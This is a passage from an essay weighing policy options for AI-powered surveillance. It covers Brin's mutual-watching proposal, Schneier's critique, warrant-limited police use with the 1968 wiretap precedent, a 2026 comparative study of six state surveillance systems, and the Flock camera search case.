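David Brin, a physicist and science fiction writer, proposed almost the opposite in *The Transparent Society* (1998). He imagined two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other, any resident can look through any camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin expected cameras to spread regardless of the law, and thought a ban would mostly leave them in the hands of the powerful. He therefore argued that the public should insist on being able to watch whoever is watching them.

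Some of the record supports Brin. Reporters could examine how Chula Vista's police use drones because the city publishes the flight paths, and bystanders' phone videos have exposed police violence that official reports left out. In 2025 activists used AI to reconstruct the covered part of masked immigration agents' faces and searched for matches online. But such software guesses what is under the mask, so it can also lead people to someone innocent.

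The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal information does not produce equal power. A police officer who checks someone's identity can arrest them, but a person who learns the officer's name can at most complain. Likewise, a stalker's victim gains little from knowing where the stalker lives.

Mutual watching has also proved hard to maintain. Americans could listen to their local police for decades, until departments encrypted their radios, and ICEBlock lasted a few months in Apple's App Store. Brin's idea works best as a rule for officials on duty, because applying it to everyone would take away the privacy of people who hold no power over others.

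### Leaving the strongest tools to the state

The remaining strategy is to let police use AI perception with a judge's permission and forbid most private use. Police can have good reasons to identify a face or an anonymous account, such as finding a kidnapped child or someone threatening to kill. Giving police a lawful route could also make the ban on private use easier to enforce, as with wiretaps after 1968.

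The cost of paying people to listen has probably limited wiretaps more than warrant rules have. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, or one for every 180 people, and still relied on even more informants. If AI does the listening and looking, a government can watch far more people with the same staff. A warrant rule that worked when each case took weeks of labour may limit surveillance much less when a search takes seconds.

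A state with exclusive use of a surveillance tool may also resist fixing the flaw that the tool exploits. In *Your Secret Stingray's No Secret Anymore*, Pell and Soghoian argue that American agencies treated even the name of their phone interception equipment as a secret to protect their own use of it. The secrecy kept the public from discussing a flaw that criminals and foreign governments could also exploit.

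*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) gives more reason for concern. It compares six AI systems for surveillance, policing and military use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The researchers found that the same kinds of features help authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected the features to differ greatly. Governments reused administrative records for policing or political punishment, legal gaps left misuse unpunished, and staff ignored procedures meant to keep a human in charge.

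They also found that systems under central executive control, especially in security and military agencies, often escaped formal oversight. Dividing control among many agencies and companies did not solve the problem, because it became unclear who was responsible. One of their six cases, the number-plate cameras that Flock Safety supplies to American police, is an example. 404 Media reported that in May 2025 a sheriff's officer in Texas searched more than 83,000 of these cameras across the country for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The search included cameras in states where abortion was legal, and the towns that had installed them made no decision about whether to help.

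Sania and colleagues can't show how common such problems are, because they chose systems that were already used for surveillance, prediction or information control and that had enough public documentation in English. They also didn't compare these systems with well-run ones. A Dutch system and a Chinese one can share a weakness and do very different amounts of harm. But the cases show that elections and courts don't automatically prevent these weaknesses, so a democracy can't safely assume that a state monopoly on AI perception would stay within its original limits.

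Some safeguards could reduce the risk while still letting police use the tool. A law could require a warrant for each search, limit searches to serious crimes, make agencies delete the faces of people they were not looking for, and require public counts of searches. Congress has required annual figures on wiretaps since 1968, but the United States publishes no comparable count of police face searches.
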